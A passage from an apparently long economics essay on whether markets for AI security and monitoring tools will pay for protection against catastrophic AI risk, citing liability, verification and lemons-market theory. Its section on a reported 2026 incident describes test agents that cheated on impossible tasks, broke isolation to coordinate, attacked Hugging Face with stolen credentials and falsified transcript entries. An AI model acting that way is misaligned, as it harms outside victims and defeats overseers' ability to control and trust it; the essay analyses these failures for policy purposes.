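- Ordinary incidents: the company's expected loss is $400,000 a year. It should spend $100,000.
- The catastrophe, as the company sees it: the expected loss is $20,000 a year. The first dollar of spending would save it only 20 cents, so it should spend nothing.
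- The catastrophe, as society sees it: the expected loss is $10 million a year. Somebody should spend $900,000, which would reduce the risk to a tenth of what it was.

So a company that would benefit somewhat from protection against catastrophes may still buy none. The exact figures depend on α, which nobody has measured for agents, and on the assumption that spending is equally effective against both kinds of risk.

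The 37% ceiling does not always hold. It assumes that the company already has some security in place, so that it can add protection in small amounts without first paying a large fixed cost. Gordon and Loeb also left open whether the ceiling holds for other formulas, and Willemson shows in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it doesn't. Some of Willemson's cases meet all their conditions, yet the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings it close to 100%. But in every version of the model, the best amount is no more than the company's own expected loss, so even at 100% the invented company would spend at most $20,000 a year on preventing the catastrophe.

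Gordon and Loeb also say that their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses. It assumes that a company treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as a sure loss of the same average size. A company facing ruin may well not do that, and its fear would make it spend more. But to spend as much as society would want, the invented company would have to fear losing its $2 billion as much as society fears losing $1 trillion.

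In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added external harm to the model. They found that, under similar conditions, it raises the socially best level of spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss. For the invented company's catastrophe, that is at most about $3.7 million a year. The White House Council of Economic Advisers likewise warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that external harm may lead companies to underinvest in cybersecurity even when they act rationally.

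### Developers have more to lose

Unlike most deployers, the leading developers aren't tiny compared with a $1 trillion catastrophe, but Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks even they are too small to pay for the damage their models could do. In his example, quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker 2026), somebody uses one of Anthropic's models in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, which Ball values at $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid for this. Ball concludes that such companies have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophes if doing so costs them anything now.

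Ball is more persuasive here because he is not enthusiastic about regulation. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) describes him as torn, in a post from around the same time, between a strong case against broad rules for AI and risks that are hard to dismiss. Ball was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. By October he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

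Baker agrees with the structure of the argument but thinks "little incentive" is too strong. He supposes that the developer would fail after losing $400 billion, since much of its market value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected loss is $500 million for society and $40 million for the developer.

The developer's incentive is therefore 8% of what it should be. That doesn't mean it would do only 8% of the spending, because the first safeguards it buys usually do the most good. When Baker allows for this, the developer spends $13.3 million, and society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The remaining risk is much further from what society would want. With the developer's choice, society still faces an expected loss of about $109 million, compared with $8.7 million if the developer had spent the larger amount. (Baker gives $122 million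 for the first of these, but his other figures imply $109 million.)

I think the best reply to the judgment-proof problem is that some developers are large enough to bear a substantial share of the losses, at least for mid-sized catastrophes. A developer that could lose $400 billion would bear 40% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe, while the hypothetical deployer would bear 0.2%.

But the developer bears that cost only if courts hold it responsible for what other people do with its models. A large developer may also have more to gain from taking risks, and some possible catastrophes, such as a pandemic that kills a large part of humanity, are too big for any company's assets to matter. A large A also doesn't always seem to produce good security in practice. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that workshop participants thought many frontier labs still protected their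 model weights more like universities or startups. They worried that a wide range of people could turn a stolen model into a weapon, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the lab.

### Who the customers are

A company might also buy or build more safety because its customers insist on it. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares four markets for AI. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be relatively cautious customers, which should push AI companies toward safety. But consumers often know much less than the seller about the risks, and other people may bear part of the harm. The fourth market is a developer's own internal use of AI, such as for better ad targeting. CNAS worries that this use is less transparent and creates risks that governments will find hard to manage.

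The paper draws on dozens of confidential interviews but doesn't measure what any of these customers pay for safety. Its ranking seems plausible, but a cautious business worries mostly about its own losses. A bank will ask hard questions about whether an agent could leak customer data or make illegal lending decisions. It has much less reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of the damage.

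Governments are the exception because they pay for much of the response to a disaster and answer to the people it harms, which gives them good reason to consider nearly all the domestic harm. A government could refuse to buy from developers that don't test for dangerous capabilities. But an official buying an agent to schedule appointments may think only about the agency's own problems, so the government would probably need a deliberate purchasing policy, which would be closer to regulation than to ordinary competition.

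When developers use their own models internally, no outside customer is there to demand safety. If developers come to earn more by using their best models themselves than by selling access to them, customers will have less influence over how safe those models are.

### Potential victims as buyers

The people who would suffer from a catastrophe have the strongest reason to prevent it. If the $1 trillion loss were split evenly among a million companies, each would lose $1 million. Halving the risk would then be worth $5 a year to each company and $5 million a year to all of them together, which equals its value to society. So the demand that the optimistic argument depends on exists, but it is spread among companies that may have no dealings with the deployer.

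Companies can spend the money on defending themselves. Stout expects much of the protection against misuse to come from defensive AI that spreads across companies and eventually reaches individuals. He prefers clear rules against specific kinds of misuse to general oversight of AI systems, which he fears would slow that spread. His argument is serious for cyberattacks, because a factory that keeps intruders out is safer no matter whose agent is attacking it. But a company's own defenses do less against some other threats. A hospital can buy a generator in case of a blackout, but it can't buy much protection against a new pathogen.

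Victims would find it harder to pay for safety at the source, because somebody would have to collect $5 from each of a million companies and pay the deployer to restrain its agent. Any company that refused to contribute would get the same protection, so most would be tempted to refuse. Economists call this kind of protection a public good. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh uses the same idea in a speech (Australian Treasury, 2026) to explain why markets and governments probably spend too little on preventing human extinction. He adds that much of the benefit would go to future generations, who can't pay for it today.

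### Reputation and backlash

A company that causes harm may lose customers as well as pay damages. If a $20 million payment error also drives away $20 million of business, the hypothetical company will pay twice as much to prevent it. The risk of losing customers therefore increases demand for protection against ordinary errors, but it doesn't make the company pay more to prevent the $1 trillion catastrophe, because the $2 billion it would lose already includes the value of its reputation.

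A company can also damage its reputation by being open about misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude models in a sophisticated cyberattack. The Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* points out that a company which discloses such misuse risks a lower valuation, a damaged reputation and trouble with regulators, while rivals that stay silent risk nothing. So a company can protect its reputation either by preventing incidents or by keeping quiet about them, and keeping quiet is often cheaper.

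Fear of a political backlash could lead companies to spend more on safety than fear of bankruptcy does, because a backlash doesn't require a catastrophe. Suppose the invented company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a frightening near miss, after which the government would suspend its product, costing the company $100 million. Halving that chance is worth $50,000 a year to the company, five times what it would pay to halve the chance of the catastrophe itself. If the same safeguard reduces both risks, the threat of suspension can justify spending on protection against catastrophe that the threat of bankruptcy alone would not.

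Events in 2026 show that governments can react this quickly. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown security flaws in software, and held back its public release. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, writes that the Trump administration had been firmly pro-innovation until then, and that Mythos changed the debate. The White House soon pressured Anthropic over how it deployed the model.

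However, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes the intervention as improvised, with no specific legal authority and no set thresholds. A developer can't easily buy safeguards to prevent intervention if nobody knows what would satisfy the government. Anthropic had also announced the danger itself, so other developers could conclude that they should say less. And new restrictions may fall on the whole industry, in which case a careless developer bears only part of the harm from the backlash it causes, and the rest falls on its rivals, including careful ones.

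### Founders and staff who care

All of these replies assume that companies want money. Some of the people who run them also want to avoid killing anybody, and the company's assets don't limit this motive. Suppose the invented company's managers count each dollar of harm to outsiders as one cent of harm to the company. They would pay about $60,000 a year to halve the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe, instead of $10,000. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, they would pay about $510,000, whereas managers who cared only about the company would still pay $10,000. A little concern for outsiders can therefore increase spending on safety more than a lot of extra assets would.

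Some AI developers have leaders who care a great deal about harm to others. In January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published a 38-page warning about AI. He worries that governments, technology companies and the public greatly underestimate what could go wrong, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's legal exposure alone is unlikely to explain its voluntary waiting periods.

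But Amodei also puts the risk of an extinction-level event from AI at between 10% and 25%, as Lawfare reports, and his company continues to build some of the most advanced models in the world. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why even people who care unusually much about humanity's future might take such risks. The personal benefits of going ahead may be large compared with one person's share of the danger. And if rivals would build a similar system anyway, holding back reduces the danger much less than it first appears to. A founder may believe, perhaps rightly, that building AI is better than leaving it to others, but the safeguards that founder can adopt still depend partly on how fast the others are moving.

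Concern of this kind is also much less likely to guide the purchase of trust tools. At a retailer or a bank, a security officer with a fixed budget decides which tools to buy. Few employers would want the officer to spend that budget on a risk that costs the company $20,000 a year on average when misdirected payments cost it $400,000.

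## When protection against ordinary losses also prevents catastrophes

A security officer who won't spend anything on preventing a $1 trillion catastrophe may still make one less likely, because limits on the company's own agents also restrain anyone who hijacks them. If the overlap premise is right, this happens often enough that it hardly matters which losses companies have in mind when they buy trust tools. The premise is the strongest part of the optimistic argument because it only requires companies to protect themselves.

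### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, argues that some tools can earn a profit and also improve the safety of AI systems much more capable than today's. He means systems that could do AI safety research by themselves, including projects that would take a human expert six months or more. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior and now also builds monitoring tools for coding agents, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

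Hobbhahn's argument depends on two kinds of transfer. The first is from today's systems to later ones. He expects more capable systems to be scaled-up versions of today's, with the same basic architecture and much more training. If so, much of what toolmakers learn now will still apply. For example, he expects agents to keep using English and code to deal with other software for some time, even if nobody can follow their reasoning, so a monitor that reads an agent's commands should still have something to read. He adds that his argument should not convince people who think safety requires a theoretical breakthrough.

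Work on one safety problem can also help with another. Few customers will pay to find out whether a model is scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), but many will pay to stop leaks of private data. Hobbhahn thinks these problems are mostly different but overlap in two ways. Sometimes both need the same method, so a company that has built a well-calibrated monitor for leaks can adapt it to look for sabotage. Sometimes one solution covers both, as when access controls that stop a dishonest employee also limit what a misaligned model can do.

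If protection against ordinary losses also does enough to prevent catastrophes, the market supplies feedback that safety researchers otherwise lack. Disasters are too rare to learn from, but a toolmaker with many customers sees ordinary failures all the time and can test each fix on real data. The market could also be very large. Hobbhahn puts IT security at about 5–10% of the IT market and thinks AI safety might reach a similar share.

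In a longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn concedes that almost everything depends on transfer, and that if too little carries over, turning research into a product is a distraction. He also concedes that theoretical work and most governance work don't make good products. Customers can also pull a company off course. It might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, who then ask for capability evaluations and training environments, which pay better. Or it might find that developers are too small a market and turn to ordinary businesses, whose needs may have no clear connection with extreme risks. Founders can nearly always find a reason why the profitable choice is also the safe one, and Hobbhahn worries about doing this himself. One contributor to *AI safety needs startups*, who also favors for-profit safety companies, admits that such companies have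 so far had a very bad record of sticking to their aims.

Hobbhahn considers monitoring the most promising product, but says that nobody has yet verified this in practice. He also doesn't think the market would solve the problem by itself. He expects companies that only want profit to arrive too late, because toolmakers have to prepare for a catastrophe before any customer has suffered one. So he wants people who care about extreme risks to found the companies.

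His argument is also mainly about which tools will exist, whereas the overlap premise is about what tools do where their buyers install them. A vendor might perfect a monitor on banks' agents and then offer it to an AI developer. That makes safety cheaper for the developer, but the monitor protects nobody there until the developer buys it.

### Five routes to a catastrophe

A trust tool has high spillover if companies install it for their own reasons at a point that the disaster would have to pass through. Nobody seems to have measured spillover for these tools, so the ratings below are based on argument.

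Protection against ordinary losses does the most to prevent catastrophes when the danger is an agent misusing its own credentials. Suppose an electricity company lets an agent switch substations on and off. A mistake at one substation would cost the company money, so it gives the agent a token that works for one substation at a time and has a person approve each shutdown. These limits would also hinder an attempt to black out the whole region. They restrict what the agent can do whether it is mistaken, hijacked or pursuing an aim of its own. But the agent still needs some dangerous permissions to do its job, and a very capable one may find a flaw in the software that enforces the limits.

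Protecting model weights from commercial theft also gives some protection against catastrophe. A developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its newest model, since a rival with a copy could sell the same service without paying for the training. The login controls and monitoring that protect the model from rivals also make it harder for terrorists to steal. However, the commercial reason weakens as the model ages, while a two-year-old model that is worth little to a rival may still be just as useful for an attack. The developer may also not have enough commercial reason to pay for defenses against a foreign intelligence service, which cost far more than defenses against an ordinary thief. Developers that publish their weights have no reason to guard against theft, because anyone can already download them.

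Protections against ordinary losses do little to stop an agent from helping someone make biological weapons. A retailer's filter looks for planted instructions and leaks of customer data, because those cost the retailer money. Its vendor could add a check for questions about pathogens fairly easily, but the retailer would gain almost nothing from it. Even if 999 companies out of 1,000 added the check, someone who wanted help could go to the last one. Limits on an agent's credentials, by contrast, protect whatever that agent can reach, no matter what other companies do. The model's developer is better placed to block help with weapons, since its safeguards cover all the customers who use the model and it has a reputation to protect. But a strict filter also refuses legitimate questions from biologists, who are paying customers, so commercial pressure can work against safety.

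The tools that deployers buy offer little protection against models the developer uses internally, because those tools aren't installed on the developer's systems. The developer has some reason to monitor these models itself, since an agent could delete research data or waste expensive computing time. But these ordinary losses may not justify enough monitoring to catch a model that behaves well on everyday tasks and misbehaves only when it has a chance to do serious harm.

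Spillover is also low for faults that many companies share. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If their failures are independent, about ten companies lose money in a typical year. If they all depend on the same faulty software, which could even be a popular trust tool, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a combined $1 billion on a single day in the other year. Each company's expected loss is $10,000 a year in both cases, so each will pay the same amount for protection. Each has little reason to pay extra for a different model or gateway from everybody else's, although that variety would prevent the $1 billion loss.

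### What the by-product is worth

Let s be the share of a company's catastrophic risk that a tool removes. If credential misuse made up a fifth of that risk, and the tool halved that part and left the rest unchanged, s would be 10%.

The hypothetical company with $2 billion in assets would pay up to $200,000 a year for a tool that halves its chance of an ordinary $20 million incident. Its possible $1 trillion catastrophe costs society an average of $10 million a year. If s is 10%, the tool also saves society $1 million a year, but the company gains only $2,000 of this because it can't lose more than it owns. The unpriced benefit is about five times the tool's private value.

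This result strongly supports the optimists. The company's purchase also greatly benefits the public, though the company didn't intend it, and the benefit is worth having even if s is well below 10%. At 2%, the tool's protection against catastrophe is worth as much to society as its protection against bad payments is to the buyer.

But nothing in the market pushes s upward. Suppose two tools cost the same:

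- Tool A saves the company $200,000 a year in ordinary losses, and its s is 1%.
- Tool B saves it $190,000 a year, and its s is 30%.

The company values A at $200,200 and B at $196,000, including its own small share of the catastrophe losses, so it buys A. But society would be about $2.9 million a year better off with B. A vendor that raised s from 1% to 30% could charge this customer only $5,800 a year more for the improvement, and might earn more by making the dashboard easier to read.

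### When reassurance leads to more agents

The calculation so far assumes that the company runs the same number of agents with the tool as without it, but it may well run more with the tool. CrowdStrike's chief executive promotes its stop switch on the ground that companies can run more agents with it.

Suppose that catastrophic risk is proportional to the number of agents. The tool multiplies the risk from each agent by 1 − s, so the total returns to its old level when the company has 1/(1 − s) times as many agents as before. That is growth of

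s / (1 − s)

For s = 10%, it comes to 11%.

| s | Benefit to society with no extra agents | Growth in agents that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200,000 a year | 2% |
| 10% | $1 million a year | 11% |
| 25% | $2.5 million a year | 33% |
| 50% | $5 million a year | 100% |

The company might not notice that it had deployed too many agents. Its tool halves the ordinary risk from each agent, so the company can double the number of agents without increasing its ordinary losses. By then its catastrophic risk has risen by 80%, and the expected cost to society has risen from $10 million to $18 million a year.

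Only growth that the tool causes should count against it. If the company would have doubled its agents anyway, the expected cost without the tool would have been $20 million, so the tool still saves $2 million. Extra agents also do useful work, which may be worth some additional risk.

The assumption that risk is proportional to deployment could be wrong in either direction. A hundred more agents that schedule meetings add very little to the risk of a blackout. If risk grew only with the square root of the number of agents, that number would have to grow by 23% to cancel a 10% benefit. But agents that can cooperate may be more dangerous together than separately. If risk grew with the square of their number, about 5% growth would cancel the same benefit.

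A reader raised this problem in the comments on *The case for AGI safety products*, asking whether companies would deploy less AI if nobody built safety monitors. The person who replied, apparently Hobbhahn, granted that good monitors will probably make commercial AI more useful, but described the harm from faster coding outside the AI labs as very small and thought a monitor was unlikely to speed up progress at the frontier. The reader answered that monitors would still make it more profitable to develop new models. Neither side had data. How much trust tools increase deployment is an empirical question, and when s is small, the overlap premise depends heavily on the answer.

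### Work that nobody checks

Companies can also deploy agents with little checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this is rational when a company doesn't pay for its agents' failures.

In their model, each task has two costs. The cost of having an agent do it falls as computing power grows. The cost of having a person verify the result is

(wage × time until the result is known) / experience

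where the experience is the stock of human expertise available for checking. A company automates a task if the agent is cheaper than a worker, and verifies the result only if verification costs less than the budget it has set. When agents are cheap and verification is expensive, the work goes ahead unchecked.

For example, if the finance agent pays the wrong account, the supplier who hasn't been paid will complain within weeks, so checking the payment is fairly cheap. If another agent rewrites the same system's security settings, it might leave a hole that nobody exploits for two years. Verifying that work properly means hiring an expert who is willing to take responsibility for it.

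The company sets its budget by weighing the cost of verification against the share of the harm from unverified work that it would have to pay for. As that share approaches zero, so does the reason to verify, and the budget falls to the lowest feasible level. The hypothetical company would pay for effectively 100% of the harm from misdirected payments but only 0.2% of the harm from the $1 trillion catastrophe. It would therefore check the payments carefully and the security settings much less, at least where the only serious danger was to other people.

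The model adds two points to the earlier argument about capped losses. First, companies verify less when their agents are better aligned, because each unchecked agent does less expected damage. More reliable agents can therefore lead to less oversight, just as a trust tool can lead to more agents. Second, verification gets more expensive over time. People learn to check work by doing that work, and as agents take over junior jobs, fewer people will get the practice.

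Catalini and colleagues describe using one AI to check another, the obvious way to save money, as an illusion. If the checker has the same blind spots as the agent, it will approve the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. AI checkers get cheaper as computing power grows, so a company can report that it verifies nearly everything even if its checker misses these mistakes.

This argument is entirely theoretical. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared errors without estimating it, and they describe their treatment of AI checkers, like their other extensions of the core model, as only a sketch. They show how unverified deployment could be rational, but they don't measure how much checking companies do.

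Separate evidence suggests that AI models share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are also more similar between models from the same developer. In an experiment with AI judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar dependence across many different panels, so agreement among eight of ten judges can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

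Using models from different developers only partly reduces the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families, and had both models in a pair judge the same claims. Some claims contradicted each other, so if both models accepted two contradictory claims, they had certainly made a mistake together. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not remove the shared blind spot.

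The average correlation in that study was about 0.25, low enough for a second checker to be useful. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors were independent, 4% of faults would get past both, but with a correlation of 0.25, 8% do. That is twice as many as a company assuming independence would expect, though the second checker still catches 60% of the faults the first one missed. The correlation may be higher when a model checks another model's work, which this study didn't test.

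AI checkers can also perform poorly for other reasons. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers on an agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in Southeast Asia. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed. It detected invented statistics and replies in the wrong language, which are visible in a single message, but missed errors that depended on the whole conversation, such as mistakes about what was in the customer's cart. The study covered only one judge in one system, and a better-designed judge might do much better.

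This matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary losses. If an AI judge overlooks wrong orders, customers complain and the company eventually fixes the judge. But if it overlooks the early signs of a dangerous action that agents almost never take, nobody may find out until an agent takes it. Supervision may also be getting harder. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general notes that the company's own research found more capable models harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

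### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The incident is a hard case for the premise that protection against ordinary losses also prevents catastrophes. The agents misused access, a kind of failure where this spillover should be highest, but they did so during a developer's internal testing, where it should be low.

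The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to isolate them from each other. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part anyway.

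Working together, the agents reached some goals that none could have reached alone. This suggests that risk may grow faster than the number of agents, although one incident can't show how fast.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, with help from AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions.

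Most kinds of trust tool had some bearing on the incident:

- Identity and authorization tools could have limited what each agent could reach. OpenAI said that its agents used stolen credentials, according to Boone. They also used a previously unknown software flaw, which such tools don't fix.
- Gateways could have restricted the agents' access to the internet and to each other.
- Runtime monitors could have noticed hundreds of agents cooperating, and stopped them.
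- Audit tools could have recorded the attack, but only if the agents couldn't influence the record. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A hash chain wouldn't help with that, because it can't tell whether an entry was true to begin with.
- Red-team testing could have found weaknesses in the test environment before OpenAI put the agents in it.

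Filters would have helped less, because OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack and would not have wanted a filter to stop them.

OpenAI would have had to buy or build these tools. Hugging Face could spend more on its own security, and has good reasons to, but then the victim would be paying for protection against someone else's experiment.

The harm fell partly on outsiders. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's staff also had to deal with the attack. OpenAI suffered too, because its agents compromised parts of its research infrastructure. It therefore had an ordinary, selfish reason to contain them better, as the overlap premise requires, but that reason was not enough to prevent the incident. Afterwards OpenAI announced more isolated test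 environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. So the incentive worked, but only after the harm, which would be too late in a real catastrophe.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. One would expect this pattern if customer demand produced the safeguards. It also has an innocent explanation, because evaluators need to see what a model can do without restraints. But a developer that removes a model's restraints needs stronger containment. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape, and notes that by the company's own account it learned that it had lost control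 only days later, from Hugging Face.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If so, outsiders could not have known how much risk they were bearing, and neither could customers who wanted a more careful developer.

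The suit could raise the cost of such incidents for OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if the court counted a violation for every person the company had misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order. Either could cost far more than the per-violation penalties and would give OpenAI a financial reason to buy the containment tools before the next test.

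## Security products whose quality buyers cannot see

A company with a good reason to buy protection still has to choose a product that works. The visible-quality premise is that buyers can tell good trust tools from bad ones. This is roughly true of everyday functions, such as holding a payment for approval, but much less true of a tool's ability to catch unusual attacks, and hardly true at all of protection against catastrophes.

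### How bad tools can drive out good ones

The standard theory of markets where buyers can't judge quality comes from a paper about used cars, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Akerlof assumed that sellers know whether their cars are good or bad ("lemons", in American slang) and buyers don't. Good and bad cars then have to sell at the same price.

The same can happen with trust tools. Suppose a good filter costs its maker $100 per customer and is worth $150 to the buyer, while a bad one costs $20 and is worth $30. If half the filters on sale are good, an unlabeled filter is worth $90 on average, and buyers will offer no more than that. The makers of good filters would lose $10 on every sale, so they leave the market. Once buyers notice that only bad filters remain, the price falls to $30 or less.

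Good makers can stay if there are enough of them. When a share q of the filters is good, the average filter is worth

150q + 30(1 − q)

which reaches $100 when q is about 58%.

Even when more than 58% of filters are good, good makers earn less than bad ones. If 70% are good, buyers will pay up to $114, so a good maker earns $14 per customer and a bad one earns $94. Unlike the owner of a used car, who can't do much about its quality, a toolmaker can choose to make a cheaper product. With 100 makers of equal size, one that switches from good to bad saves $80 per customer and lowers the price buyers will pay by only $1.20.

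In Akerlof's own, more extreme example, cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1, owners sell only cars worth 1 or less to them. Those cars average 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to buyers, who therefore won't pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so nobody sells a car, even though every sale could have benefited both sides.

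Security companies sell a lot of products, so their customers must know something about quality, or at least think they do. In the mailing-list post *interesting paper on the economics of security*, Leichter (2007) objected that security products aren't much like used cars, because each used car is unique, while customers of a filter all get much the same software. If one customer finds out how good the filter is, the rest could learn from that. This is a good objection wherever somebody can find out how good the product is.

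### What buyers can check

Economists distinguish goods by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a chair, before buying it, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, after using it. They may never be able to judge a credence good. A driver, for example, may never learn whether the part a mechanic replaced was faulty. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) calls security products credence goods but defines these as products whose effectiveness buyers can't observe until after purchase, which is closer to an experience good. The distinction matters because bad experience goods eventually lose customers.

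Most trust tools are a mixture:

| Tools | Can check before buying | Can learn from use | May never learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and authorization | Whether a token for one task opens anything else | How much work the permissions take | Whether a very capable agent could get around the limits |
| MCP gateways and scanners | Whether the gateway blocks a forbidden tool | Delays and broken connections | Which malicious add-ons the scanner missed |
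| Runtime security | Whether the stop switch works in a drill | How often it interrupts harmless work | Whether it would notice an agent hiding its actions |
| Filters | How they do against known attacks | False alarms, and missed attacks that cost money | Missed attacks that did no visible damage |
| Audit and observability | Whether the log of a trial run is complete | How quickly staff can trace a mistake | Whether an agent falsified an entry |
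| Red-team testing | How many attacks it tries | Whether the weaknesses it reports are real | Weaknesses it missed and nobody has exploited |

Identity tools and gateways are the closest to search goods, and audit tools are mainly experience goods. Filters and runtime monitors are experience goods for common failures and credence goods for rare ones. Red-team tests and scanners are largely credence goods, since a clean result could mean that the agent is safe or that the test was poor. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) notes that the documentation for Cisco's scanner of agent add-ons includes the caveat "No findings does not mean no risk."

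Buyers can generally judge a limit more easily than a detector. They can test a limit by trying the forbidden action and seeing whether the tool stops it, but to test a detector they need examples of attacks that resemble future ones. This supports the optimistic argument somewhat, because limits on an agent's credentials also do more than most tools to prevent catastrophes.

Quality is hardest for buyers to see when a tool protects against rare catastrophes. Suppose that 1,000 companies, each with a 2% yearly chance of an ordinary incident and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, install a tool that supposedly halves both. They should expect about 20 ordinary incidents a year if the tool is worthless and about 10 if it works, so their combined records would show the difference fairly soon. But they should expect a catastrophe only once in 100 years if the tool is worthless and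 once in 200 years if it works. After ten years, there would still be about a 90% chance that no company using a worthless tool had suffered a catastrophe.

### What cybersecurity buyers and sellers know

For decades, cybersecurity companies have sold products whose quality buyers can't see. Schneier (2007), in *How Security Companies Sucker Us With Lemons*, describes Secustick, a USB drive that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said that French intelligence had approved it and that many militaries and banks used it. Tweakers.net then found that the drive didn't erase itself or encrypt its data, and that anyone could bypass the password. Schneier, a well-known security expert, had a rival drive from Kingston and admitted that he couldn't tell whether it was better, since both companies made the same claims.

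In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) adds that the person choosing a product may not be the one who suffers when it fails. Managers often buy products they know to be mediocre or even defective from big-name suppliers because doing so makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong, a practice company lawyers call due diligence. Anderson and Moore note that developers get no reward for strengthening their code when most users can't tell good security from bad.

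In these accounts, at least the seller knows how good the product is. Grigg (2008) disputes this in *The Market for Silver Bullets*. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but neither the owner nor the manufacturer can easily check that it reduces burglaries, because real burglars look for weaknesses the test did not cover. On this view, many sellers of bad products sincerely believe their products work.

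Anderson provides some support for this with an example about software flaws. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and in one year an attacker finds one while the defenders find 100,000. The chance that the defenders have found the attacker's bug is only 10%. So a vendor could test its product far more thoroughly than any attacker and still not know whether the next attack will succeed.

Grigg thinks buyers who lack information copy each other. A company that bought an unusual product would get the blame after a breach, whereas one that had followed "best practices" could point out that everybody else did the same. Once an industry has settled on a set of products, no company wants to be the first to drop one or try something better.

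Grigg's evidence is anecdotal, and the two theories probably apply to different failures. Secustick's maker could easily have found out that the data wasn't encrypted, so the drive fits the lemons model. Nobody knows how well today's monitors would handle a much more capable agent that was trying to avoid them, so protection against such an agent fits Grigg's model better. A law that made vendors disclose what they know would help against lemons, but where vendors don't know either, new research is needed.

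Several surveys suggest that buyers are unhappy. Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020) draws on interviews with more than 100 people, about half of them chief information security officers and the rest vendors, regulators, assessors and other executives. Ninety percent said security technology had a problem with effectiveness. None could point to a common definition of effectiveness, and many said they hadn't thought about the question before. Only about 20% of the security officers mentioned penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems.

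Bitdefender's *CISOs are skeptical about cybersecurity vendor claims, study shows* reports on a 2019 Valimail survey with 296 responses. Forty-two percent said security products sometimes deliver value but that this is difficult or impossible to prove. Forty-four percent thought most or all vendors obscure their technology with hard-to-understand descriptions.

Neither study measures how well the products work. If buyers can't judge effectiveness, their complaints are good evidence that they are unsure but weak evidence that the products are ineffective. The sponsors also had their own interests. Garrison Technology, a security vendor, paid for the author's time on the Debate Security study, and Valimail sells email security. Debate Security's interviewers suggested the economic explanation before asking subjects whether they agreed with it, and everyone who saw a problem with effectiveness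 agreed.

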